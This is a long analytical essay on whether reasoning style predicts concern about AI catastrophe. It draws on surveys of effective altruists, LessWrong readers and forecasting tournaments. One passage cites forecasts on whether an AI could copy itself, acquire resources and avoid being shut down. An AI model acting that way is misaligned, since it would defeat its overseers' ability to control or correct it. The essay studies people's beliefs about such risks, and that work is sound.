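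The CRT result has a different problem, which is that exclusions may have inflated the effective altruists' scores. Law and colleagues recruited effective altruists through social media, the movement's online forum and a Slack channel, and paid them $15 each. After removing obviously fraudulent responses, they dropped 87 of the remaining 206 (42%) for failed attention checks or duplicate internet addresses. They dropped fewer than a fifth of the comparison group. Many of the 87 may have been impostors who wanted the money, in which case dropping them was right. But if some were inattentive effective altruists, the 119 who remained were unusually careful, and careful people do better on problems with a tempting wrong answer.

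Familiarity with the problems could bias the comparison in either direction. Effective altruists are likely to have read about cognitive biases, while the comparison group came from Prolific, where people who take many surveys may have seen the bat-and-ball problem before.

Unusual generosity alone probably doesn't explain the high CRT scores. The organ donors scored lower than the public on the CRT and about the same on need for cognition. The explanation is more likely to be something specific to effective altruism, such as its interest in evidence and calculation.

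Temperament probably doesn't explain the movement's attention to AI risk either. In public surveys, neurotic people tend to fear AI more, but in the 2018 EA Survey, male effective altruists scored lower on neuroticism than men in general.

### How rationalists score

The best data on rationalists come from LessWrong's 2012 reader survey, in which about 1,100 people answered at least one of a handful of reasoning questions. One resembles the questions on the CRT, though none came from it. In it, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say there's no way to know, because they aren't told whether Anne is married.

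Another question is whether a large or a small hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies born are girls. The answer is the small one, because percentages vary more when there are fewer births.

The survey's analyst also measured how involved people were in the community, combining their site use, time in the community, forum standing, meetup attendance and how much they had read of the Sequences, the forum's founding essays on reasoning. The table compares the least and most involved thirds with participants in earlier research.

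| Answer | Earlier participants | Least involved third | Most involved third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, a married person is looking at an unmarried one | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| The smaller hospital | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| $75 in 60 days, not $55 today | about 47% | 90% | 93% |

Even the least involved readers did much better than the earlier participants. These readers may have been older or better educated, since the earlier participants on the first and third questions were students. The readers were also less influenced by an irrelevant number. The survey asked American readers to generate a random number and then guess the height of the tallest redwood. Raising the number by 100 raised the average guess by 14 feet, compared with 28 to 55 feet in similar experiments.

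Differences within the community are more informative, because they suggest that membership itself may raise scores. Involvement correlated at 0.28 with the share of questions people got right. People who had read nearly all of the Sequences got 75% right, compared with 57% for those who had never heard of them. Intelligence explained little of the correlation, at least as measured by self-reported IQ and college entrance exam scores. Controlling for intelligence reduced the gap on the marriage puzzle from 27 percentage points to 24.

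The community may teach people to reason better, or good reasoners may be more likely to stay. Regulars may also have seen the puzzles already, and one reader thought the marriage question had come up on the forum before. If teaching or familiarity raises scores, then a high score partly results from belonging to the community. People who belong to it for longer also hear more about AI.

### How joining can create the difference

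Thinking style may be only weakly correlated with joining effective altruism, even if members differ greatly from the public in how they think. Members are a tiny share of the population, and a weak correlation can produce large differences at the far end of a bell curve.

If people's inclination to join a community follows a bell curve and the most inclined one in 1,000 join, members' average inclination will be 3.37 standard deviations above the public's. If a trait correlates at r with that inclination, members will average 3.37 × r standard deviations above the public on that trait.

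| r between trait and inclination to join | Gap if 1 in 100 join | Gap if 1 in 1,000 join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.01 |

With a correlation of 0.30, the average member would score higher than about 84% of the public.

A study of 96 undergraduates at New York University gives a rough idea of how strong the correlation might be for actively open-minded thinking. The students completed the Effective Altruism Interest Scale, which measures moral attitudes that draw people to the movement. 69% had never heard of effective altruism, and hardly any of the others could explain it, so the students were reacting to the ideas before the community had influenced them.

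Students who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking put more emphasis on effectiveness, meaning they were more willing to choose whatever does the most good over what appeals to them emotionally (r = 0.24). But open-minded thinking correlated only weakly with agreement with effective altruism (r = 0.10) and with interest in learning more about it (r = 0.12). Because the sample was small, the true correlation with agreement could plausibly be anywhere from -0.10 to 0.29.

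A correlation of 0.10 would produce a gap of about 0.34 standard deviations if one in 1,000 people joined. Wilks and colleagues would probably have detected a gap of that size, and Law and colleagues could easily have missed it, so it is consistent with both results. However, joining a movement is different from agreeing with it, and the students' openness to changing career, a bigger commitment than agreement, correlated with actively open-minded thinking at 0.30.

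The scale's developers suggested that open-mindedness might matter less when people first encounter effective altruism than once they get further into it, for example when they compare causes. Deciding how much priority to give AI risk involves comparing causes, which the students did not do.

The community can make its members more concerned about AI, whatever their thinking style. In a made-up example, thinking style has no effect on concern. High scorers make up half of non-members and four fifths of members. One in five non-members is concerned about AI, compared with three in five members, who have heard the case for concern from friends.

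| Group | High scorers who are concerned | Low scorers who are concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 non-members | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| 500 members | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All 1,000 people | 290 of 650 (45%) | 110 of 350 (31%) |

High and low scorers are equally concerned within each group, and the whole difference between them in the bottom row comes from who joined. A researcher who looked only at that row would conclude that high scorers are more concerned. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, as large as many real findings in this field.

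In Law and colleagues' study, effective altruists reported giving away 15.6% of their income, compared with 3.7% for the public, and they scored higher on several reasoning tests. Within each group, however, people with higher combined reasoning scores gave a smaller share of their income. The donation figures are self-reported, and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so this negative relationship may not hold up. It does show that a difference between groups can run in the opposite direction from the relationship within each group.

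The movement's most committed members give AI risk a high priority. A comment in the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes EA Survey results for more than 500 people who worked at effective altruist organisations and 800 who did direct work on the movement's causes. Both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. Years of exposure to the movement may have led them to this view, or people who already cared about AI may have been more likely to seek such jobs. Neither explanation requires them to differ from other members in how they think.

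### Need for cognition and long-term causes

The 2018 EA Survey is the only source here that compares effective altruists with one another on a measure close to concern about AI. Respondents rated how much priority effective altruists should give to several causes. Each person's score was their average rating of four long-term causes (AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks) minus their average rating of global poverty and mental health, so a positive score meant that they preferred the long-term causes.

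This preference had weak negative correlations with empathic concern, perspective taking (trying to imagine how things look to someone else) and a habit of comparing many alternatives before choosing. The survey's summary lists only perspective taking as holding after the controls and the correction for testing many traits. Several other correlations disappeared once the analysts controlled for age and sex. They did not name need for cognition among the traits that predicted the preference.

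If about 1,500 people answered both sets of questions, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07, or about 0.10 after a strict correction for testing 11 traits. It would therefore probably have detected a strong tendency for people who enjoy thinking to favour long-term causes.

A connection with AI risk in particular could have gone undetected, because AI was only one of six causes in the calculation. Suppose need for cognition correlated at 0.15 with the rating of AI risk and not at all with the other five. If the six ratings varied equally and independently, its correlation with the combined preference would be only about 0.04. A simple check would be to correlate need for cognition with the AI rating alone.

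The four-statement scale is also less precise than the full questionnaire. The usual formula predicts a reliability of about 0.56 for four average statements in a general sample. The scale's high average score adds to the problem, because someone who likes puzzles and someone who thinks about them almost constantly can both give the top response to every statement and so get the same score.

The outcome also measured priority, so it reflects values as well as beliefs about danger. The association with perspective taking, though weak, suggests that differences in values or feeling matter.

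### Range restriction

Range restriction may also have weakened correlations among effective altruists, since most of them score high on need for cognition. When people end up in a sample because of their scores on one measure, the expected correlation is:

r' = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the sample divided by the standard deviation in the population. Suppose r is 0.20 and the sample's standard deviation is half the population's, so u is 0.5. The numerator is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the denominator is √(1 − 0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.985. The expected correlation in the sample is therefore about 0.10.

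The formula assumes that the two measures are linearly related and that the spread of concern is the same at every score. The next table shows what happens to a correlation of 0.20 and how many people a study then needs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Spread compared with the population | Expected r | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 0.20 | 195 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 240 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 340 |
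| 50% | 0.10 | 760 |

A study of 119 effective altruists, like Law and colleagues', would fail to detect even the full correlation of 0.20 about four times in ten.

The spread of scores in the EA Survey was probably well over half the public's, so range restriction is a poor explanation for weak results among effective altruists. The survey's standard deviation was 0.61. For that to be half the public's, the public's would have to be 1.22, which is wider than the 1.15 or so expected if people's average scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5. If the public's standard deviation were 0.8, a more realistic guess, effective altruists would have about 76% of the public's spread, and a population correlation of 0.20 would shrink only to about 0.15. The survey was large enough to detect a correlation of that size easily.

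A trait that is only weakly related to joining a group can shift the group's average a long way without making its members alike. If need for cognition correlates at 0.30 with the inclination to join and one in 1,000 people join, members score on average one standard deviation above the public, but their scores spread only about 4% less widely. Halving the spread would require a correlation of about 0.90, which would mean that people joined almost entirely because of how much they enjoy thinking.

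Studies of other unusual groups confirm that correlations can survive selection. Professional philosophers are presumably a reflective group, but *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* found that less reflective philosophers were still more likely to believe in God, and more reflective ones to think that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world. Among the effective altruists in Law and colleagues' study, people with higher combined reasoning scores were more likely to donate to effective charities in an experimental task. That score left out the CRT, which was only loosely related to the other reasoning measures, so this result provides little evidence about cognitive reflection.

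### People who join because of AI

Range restriction occurs when people join these communities because of their thinking style. But some join because they are already worried about AI, which distorts the correlation between thinking style and concern about AI risk in a different way.

Members who don't enjoy abstract discussion probably had another strong reason to join, such as fear of an AI catastrophe. This can make need for cognition and worry negatively correlated within the group, as it can among people who know a lot about AI, even if the two are unrelated in the general public.

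Suppose need for cognition and worry each correlate at 0.30 with the inclination to join, and again one in 1,000 people join. Among new members, the two will correlate at about -0.09 if they are unrelated in the public, and at about 0.02 if they correlate at 0.10 in the public. Such selection could hide a small real effect almost completely while barely changing the spread of members' scores.

The usual correction for range restriction would not help, because it uses only the spread of scores on one measure. Researchers would need to know why people joined, or measure their thinking style and views on AI before they joined. They could survey students who, like those at New York University, have barely heard of effective altruism, and then follow the ones who get involved. High and low scorers should become more concerned by about the same amount if the community persuades people regardless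 of thinking style, but high scorers' concern should rise more if they find the argument for AI risk more convincing.

### What LessWrong's surveys could still show

No published analysis appears to connect the 2012 reasoning questions to readers' views on AI risk. Such an analysis would need to control for involvement in the community, which correlated at 0.28 with correct answers. If involvement also correlated at 0.30 with concern about AI, involvement alone would create a correlation of about 0.08 between reasoning and concern (0.28 × 0.30). But controlling for involvement could hide a real effect if good reasoners get more involved because they find the community's arguments convincing.

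LessWrong readers disagree enough for a correlation with thinking style to be visible. In the 2023 survey, 407 people rated the statement that claims of the world ending soon are "always hyperbolic and exaggerated". The average rating was 2.6 on a five-point scale, close to the middle, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The statement covers every kind of doomsday claim, and the word "always" makes it easy to reject, so it is a poor measure of concern about AI. In the 2024 survey, 62 people considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what people want. Another 75 said "sorta" and 123 said no.

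Both surveys also asked about a global catastrophe from any cause, not specifically AI. The median answer was 65% in 2023 and 30% in 2024, but the organiser labelled the later question "fixed", so a change in the question probably explains at least part of the difference.

The later surveys contain little that could measure reflection. In 2024 the organiser tested for the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Half of the respondents estimated the chances of two political events separately, and the other half estimated the chance of both happening. This can show whether the group as a whole makes the mistake, but it gives no individual scores to correlate with views on AI.

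Four other questions in the 2024 survey come closer. In them, people valued IQ points in dollars, a year of using chatbots in IQ points, LessWrong in chatbots, and LessWrong in dollars. The four answers form a loop, so the organiser could multiply them to see whether a person's valuations were consistent. People who check their answers against one another should be more consistent, but they could also look inconsistent if a fifth IQ point is worth less to them than the first. Only 149 people gave a usable answer to the question comparing LessWrong with chatbots, so a study using this loop could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.23 or larger.

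## Forecasters

Effective altruists tend to score high on measures of reflection, and many of them worry about AI. Superforecasters also score high, but the typical superforecaster puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century below 1%. Careful thinking is therefore compatible with either view. No published study appears to have tested whether more reflective forecasters give higher or lower estimates than less reflective ones.

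### How good forecasters score

Much of what psychologists know about skilled forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test, on questions open for an average of 109 days. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes the team's winning strategy of putting each year's top performers in elite teams of superforecasters, who stayed accurate across hundreds of questions.

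The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is twice the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens scores 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the CRT, close to the 2.18 that Frederick found at MIT, and 5.91 out of 7 on a seven-statement scale of actively open-minded thinking.

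These averages exclude the superforecasters, whose elite teams gave them a very different experience of the tournament. In *How generalizable is good judgment*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) describe superforecasters as more actively open-minded and more intelligent than the average forecaster, but the description includes no scores. They also gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates a set of reasoning tasks, such as revising a probability after a medical test. The superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups on every kind of task.

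Among forecasters, however, the scales predict accuracy only weakly. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected correlations from the Good Judgment Project and a later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The competition's first season used 326 volunteers, and its second used 547 Mechanical Turk workers. In the table, a positive number means high scorers forecast more accurately.

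| Forecasters | CRT | Actively open-minded thinking | Need for cognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good Judgment Project | 0.15 | 0.10 | Not listed |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, volunteers | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Mechanical Turk workers | Not listed | 0.00 | Not listed |

If CRT scores correlate with accuracy at 0.15, about 55 of every 100 forecasters who score above the median on the CRT will also be more accurate than the median forecaster. Measurement error lowers the observed correlation. The CRT had a reliability of only 0.55 in the Good Judgment Project, and correcting for error in both measures raises its correlation with accuracy from 0.15 to about 0.22. The same correction gives about 0.13 for actively open-minded thinking. Range restriction probably lowers the CRT correlation only slightly, since the forecasters' scores were spread about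 90% as widely as those in Frederick's data.

General ability also accounts for some of these correlations. In the Good Judgment Project, a test of visual pattern reasoning predicted accuracy (a correlation of 0.23) better than the CRT did. When Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, actively open-minded thinking no longer added significantly to the prediction, though it had a small independent effect in a more detailed model.

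The size of a forecaster's revisions correlated more strongly with accuracy than actively open-minded thinking, intelligence or subject knowledge did, and forecasters who changed their estimates in small steps were much more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore advise anyone looking for open-minded forecasters to watch how often forecasters revise their estimates and to pay less attention to questionnaires. In an informal poll of 30 Twitter users, 40% wrongly guessed that actively open-minded thinking would be the strongest of the four predictors.

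That advice is hard to apply to AI catastrophe. Forecasters who revise often do better in tournaments partly because news arrives before a question closes. Mellers and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when they counted only each person's first forecast on a question. An estimate of extinction risk by 2100 is closer to a first forecast, since little of the relevant news has arrived yet.

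### Skill with base rates

Good forecasters are also practised at taking the outside view. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some participants to a short course on finding comparison classes (sets of similar past cases), averaging estimates, using statistical models and avoiding common biases. Trained forecasters were more accurate (r = 0.17), and because the assignment was random, the training probably caused the improvement. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the outside view.

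Forecasters' written explanations show a similar pattern. In two studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who mentioned comparison classes more often were more accurate (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), and those who wrote more about the future were less accurate (-0.09 and -0.21).

Newer tests are designed to measure forecasting skill directly. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* introduces a one-hour assessment that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates, or how often an event happens in similar cases, predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for traditional measures of intelligence. So did skill at Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability by the right amount in response to new evidence.

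*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same project to shorten this kind of testing. The researchers started with more than a dozen tests, including the CRT, and used a statistical model to choose the most informative ones for each person. The resulting scores were closely related to accuracy in a second group of more than 1,000 people. But the model treats all the tests as measures of a single proficiency, an assumption that Merkle and colleagues call "surely incorrect", so it cannot separate reflection from general reasoning ability.

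Base rates can support different estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, depending on which past cases count as similar. Someone skilled with base rates might doubt a catastrophe because humanity has never gone extinct. The participants in one project on AI risk, described below, chose very different cases from one another.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of superforecasters and experts on this subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with bonus payments for persuasive explanations.

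The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes combined. Here a catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Outcome by 2100, from any cause | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 0.38%, compared with 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. They thought extinction from AI was unlikely, but about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. If asked which of the three risks deserved the highest priority, many of them might have chosen AI.

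The experts' estimate for AI alone was higher. In an interview in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the tournament research, recalled the two groups' AI estimates as 6% and 1%, but these match the medians for extinction from all causes, so they were probably a mistake.

Superforecasters' low estimates show that people who score high on reflection can know the case for concern and still think extinction from AI very unlikely, but not that reflection produced those estimates. Reflection could be the explanation only if the experts were less reflective than the superforecasters, and AI researchers and nuclear specialists may well score just as high on the CRT. Neither the announcement nor the abstract of the tournament's journal article mentions the CRT, need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking.

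The groups differed in other ways. According to a passage a reader quotes from the tournament's report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were more likely to have heard the case for AI risk from people they respected. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in questions about extinction.

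Some of the disagreement was not specific to AI. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear war, which Karger thought might reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. Researchers who found that reflective forecasters gave low estimates for AI would therefore need to check whether those forecasters gave low estimates for every danger.

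The format of the question can also affect estimates. In a separate public survey, people's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member guessed that superforecasters would be less affected because they are more fluent with probabilities. If numeracy reduces this effect, CRT scores could correlate with people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe merely because the CRT partly tests numeracy.

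### Defending a position

Four months of discussion changed few minds in the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically. It would be less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, especially on questions whose answers would come too late for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

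In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how much AI risk other people would forecast. The explanation describes something like myside bias, which scales of actively open-minded thinking fail to predict. If it is right, even forecasters who sincerely endorse looking for contrary evidence may not look for it on this subject.

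But one would also expect this pattern if the believers were right about AI. Someone who expects danger only from much more capable systems should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's opinions is better evidence of bias, though it could come from spending time with people who share one's views.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is modest evidence for the low estimates, because forecasters closer to the group's consensus tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. In a reanalysis of Good Judgment Project data, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that the closeness of people's first forecasts to the consensus on one set of questions had a correlation of about 0.5 with their accuracy on another set. They also cite a warning that such measures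 may miss accurate forecasters with unusual opinions. This warning applies to AI risk, because anyone who correctly foresaw an unprecedented disaster would have an unusual opinion.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project examined the disagreement more closely by recruiting people because of their views on AI risk. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts. All 11 concerned participants were experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

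They defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year. The table gives the median answers that the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
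| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains that require thinking | 90% | 88% |
| AI has at least one of several very bad effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid growing attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4, so the small narrowing of the gap was not all due to persuasion.

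The last three rows suggest that the sceptics did not reject the idea of AI catastrophe because it sounded strange. They gave a 30% chance to very bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being, and they expected AI eventually to displace humans. Most people would find both conclusions strange. Much of the disagreement was about timing, but it also concerned how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

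The sceptics may also have followed every step of the argument. Carlsmith's version has six premises, so someone who gives each about 33% arrives at roughly 0.12%, while someone who gives each about 76% arrives at 20%.

Even so, the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction seemed unlikely to them. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. Both groups were generalising from past cases, so both were taking an outside view of some kind.

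Participants differed in how much weight they gave to theoretical arguments with several steps, which is the closest this research comes to showing a difference in cognitive style. But the researchers had recruited these participants for their opinions about AI. Someone who is already worried has a reason to speak well of theoretical arguments, because much of the case for worry depends on them. The Forecasting Research Institute proposes a better test, which is to see whether the same people differ in this way when they debate other subjects. It also suggests testing whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately.

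The sceptics would have changed their minds in response to demonstrations. One of the best questions for exposing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar group found this. This tenfold increase does not suggest closed-mindedness, but their estimate would still be far below the concerned group's. Learning the answer to the question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

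### Guesses about personality

The researchers noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and communicated more by email, and suggested that the sceptics might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned participants might be higher in openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute presents both ideas as possibilities to study.

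The evidence for the first guess has other explanations. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for concerned participants. But superforecasters are used to long forecasting projects, and experts on AI risk may have needed less background reading. The sceptics' longer hours could equally be a sign of high need for cognition.

Among 311 forecasters in Atanasov and Himmelstein's reanalysis, the more conscientious ones were slightly less accurate (r = -0.13), so the sceptics' forecasts would not be more credible even if the sceptics were more conscientious.

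Openness to experience is also different from actively open-minded thinking, since a person may enjoy unfamiliar ideas without looking for evidence against them. Openness could make people both more worried about human extinction and more willing to take part in a project about it. A comment on the 2022 tournament's announcement proposes measuring the participants' personalities and comparing them with those of ordinary academics who agree to take part.

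A project this small could hardly have tested such guesses. With 11 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups on a trait only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

Forecasters' track records might show whose thinking is suited to judging AI risk. If the most accurate forecasters consistently gave low estimates, that would support the sceptics. The 2022 tournament included short-range questions partly for this purpose, and by 2025 researchers knew the answers to 38 of its 172 questions.

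Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

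This result doesn't rule out a modest relationship. Even if all 169 participants had usable scores, a correlation of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Random error in the accuracy scores would also have made any real correlation look weaker, because luck affects scores more with 38 questions than with the 121 that the average person attempted in the Good Judgment Project. Many of the 38 were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did not beat either a program that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

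Tournament scores are also a poor measure of skill with very small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 1% and someone says 0.1%, their expected Brier score is worse by only 2 × 0.009², or about 0.00016. The average score in the Good Judgment Project was 0.30. A superforecaster could make this tenfold error on hundreds of questions and still rank among the best. A larger error would be easier to detect. Saying 0.12% when the true chance is 20% worsens the expected score by about 0.08 per question, but this would show only on a set of questions where such events sometimes happen.

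More of the tournament's questions, including several about AI, will resolve in 2030. The results will show whether people who forecast well over about eight years have distinctive views on extinction, but not whether cognitive style explains those views, unless somebody also measures it. A correlation of 0.15 between CRT scores and accuracy, and of zero between accuracy and estimates of AI risk, is compatible with almost any correlation between CRT scores and those estimates. If all 169 participants took the CRT, researchers could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.21 or more between the scores and the participants' existing estimates.

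## Whether the scales measure following an argument

Superforecasters and effective altruists both tend to score high on measures of reflection, yet they tend to disagree about AI catastrophe. This would be less puzzling if the scales did not measure argument-following, which involves three things:

1. understanding an argument and judging whether its conclusion follows, whatever one thinks of the conclusion
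2. moving one's belief by an amount that fits the argument's strength
3. trusting the argument over the outside view when the two conflict.

CRT scores are closely related to the ability to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Need for cognition may make people more sensitive to the strength of an argument, and questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking measure whether respondents think people should revise their beliefs. But none of the scales measures how far respondents think a long argument about something that has never happened should be trusted, which the concerned and sceptical forecasters disagreed partly about.

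### What the items ask

The table compares typical items with the three parts of argument-following. The items on actively open-minded thinking come from versions of the scale that Stanovich and Toplak describe.

| Scale | Item | What it touches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRT | Working out the price of the ball | Checking a step in one's own reasoning |
| Need for cognition | Finding abstract thinking appealing | Willingness to read an argument at all |
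| Actively open-minded thinking | Considering evidence against one's beliefs | Moving one's belief |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Holding some beliefs too important to abandon, however good the case against them (lowers the score) | Moving one's belief |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Seeing nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues | Unclear |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Thinking intuition the best guide in decisions (lowers the score) | Trust in reasoning, but not in arguments over the outside view |

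To solve the CRT's bat-and-ball problem, people have to notice that a tempting step is wrong. This skill helps in following someone else's argument, but the correct answer isn't strange, and anyone who doubts it can check it by adding the two prices. The CRT never requires people to choose between an argument and their sense of what is plausible.

The need-for-cognition items mostly measure how much people enjoy thinking, so they are relevant to whether people will read an argument but not to what they will conclude from it.

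The actively open-minded thinking scale comes closest to measuring whether people follow an argument, especially with its item about beliefs too important to abandon. But most of its items about changing one's mind refer to evidence. Someone could agree that people should always revise their beliefs in response to evidence, yet ignore reasoning about future AI because they don't count it as evidence. The item about being undecided is also ambiguous, since people who stay undecided after hearing a strong argument may be cautious or may not have followed it.

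Rejecting intuition doesn't show that someone is following an argument either, because they could be taking the outside view instead. Two people could both distrust their intuitions about AI, with one working through Carlsmith's premises and the other counting similar predictions that failed.

### Judging an argument apart from its conclusion

Psychologists test whether people can judge an argument on its steps by giving them arguments in which logic and common sense conflict. UnHerd (2019) gives an example:

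- Anything that comes from a plant is good for you.
- Cigarettes come from a plant.
- So cigarettes are good for you.

This argument is valid because if both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true. The conclusion is false only because the first premise is. Someone who calls the argument invalid because cigarettes are deadly shows belief bias.

The same bias can make a bad argument look good. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, a study by the philosopher Nick Byrd, includes a question about whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals". It doesn't follow, even though roses are flowers. An argument of the same form would prove that cats are dogs, because all dogs have noses and cats have noses.

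Thomson and Oppenheimer gave their UCLA students eight arguments like these. Each was either valid with an unbelievable conclusion or invalid with a believable one. A student who judged only by believability would get none right, and one who guessed would average four. The students averaged 4.85, with a standard deviation of 2.85. Guessing would give a standard deviation of about 1.4, so many students must have been consistently good at the task or consistently misled.

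Scores on these arguments correlated at 0.56 with the CRT, 0.42 with the CRT-2 and 0.22 with need for cognition. About 69 of every 100 students above the median on the CRT would also be above the median at resisting belief bias, compared with about 57 of every 100 above the median in need for cognition. Controlling for numeracy lowers the correlation with the CRT from 0.56 to about 0.40, so numeracy explains only part of the link. Among Mechanical Turk workers, the correlation between the CRT and resisting belief bias was only about 0.30.

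Some researchers now treat belief bias as part of cognitive reflection. Nine of the 14 new questions in Byrd's reflection test are arguments that test for belief bias. A study that used such a test would therefore directly measure one part of following an argument.

Actively open-minded thinking is also related to judging arguments well. Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested this in the 1990s with their argument evaluation test, in which people first say how far they agree with various claims and later rate the quality of short arguments about them. Researchers then measure how closely these ratings match experts' ratings, adjusting for each person's own opinions. Stanovich and Toplak report that people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking did moderately better on the test, even after controlling for cognitive ability. They explain this by arguing that the questionnaire captures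 a habit of "cognitive decoupling", or setting aside prior beliefs while working on a problem.

People may not keep to this habit on subjects they care about. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, used arguments with political conclusions. Both liberals and conservatives had trouble recognizing valid arguments that opposed their politics and invalid ones that supported their politics. Someone who judges the cigarette argument correctly might therefore do worse with an argument about AI if they already hold a strong view on the subject.

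Someone can judge validity perfectly and still not worry about AI. Resisting belief bias stops people from rejecting the argument for AI risk just because its conclusion sounds absurd, but it doesn't determine whether they think a premise is 20% or 80% likely.

### Moving belief in proportion to an argument's strength

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far an argument should move someone. An argument's strength depends on how many times more likely a person would be to meet one this convincing if its conclusion were true than if it were false. Multiplying the person's starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If the ratio is ten, the new odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

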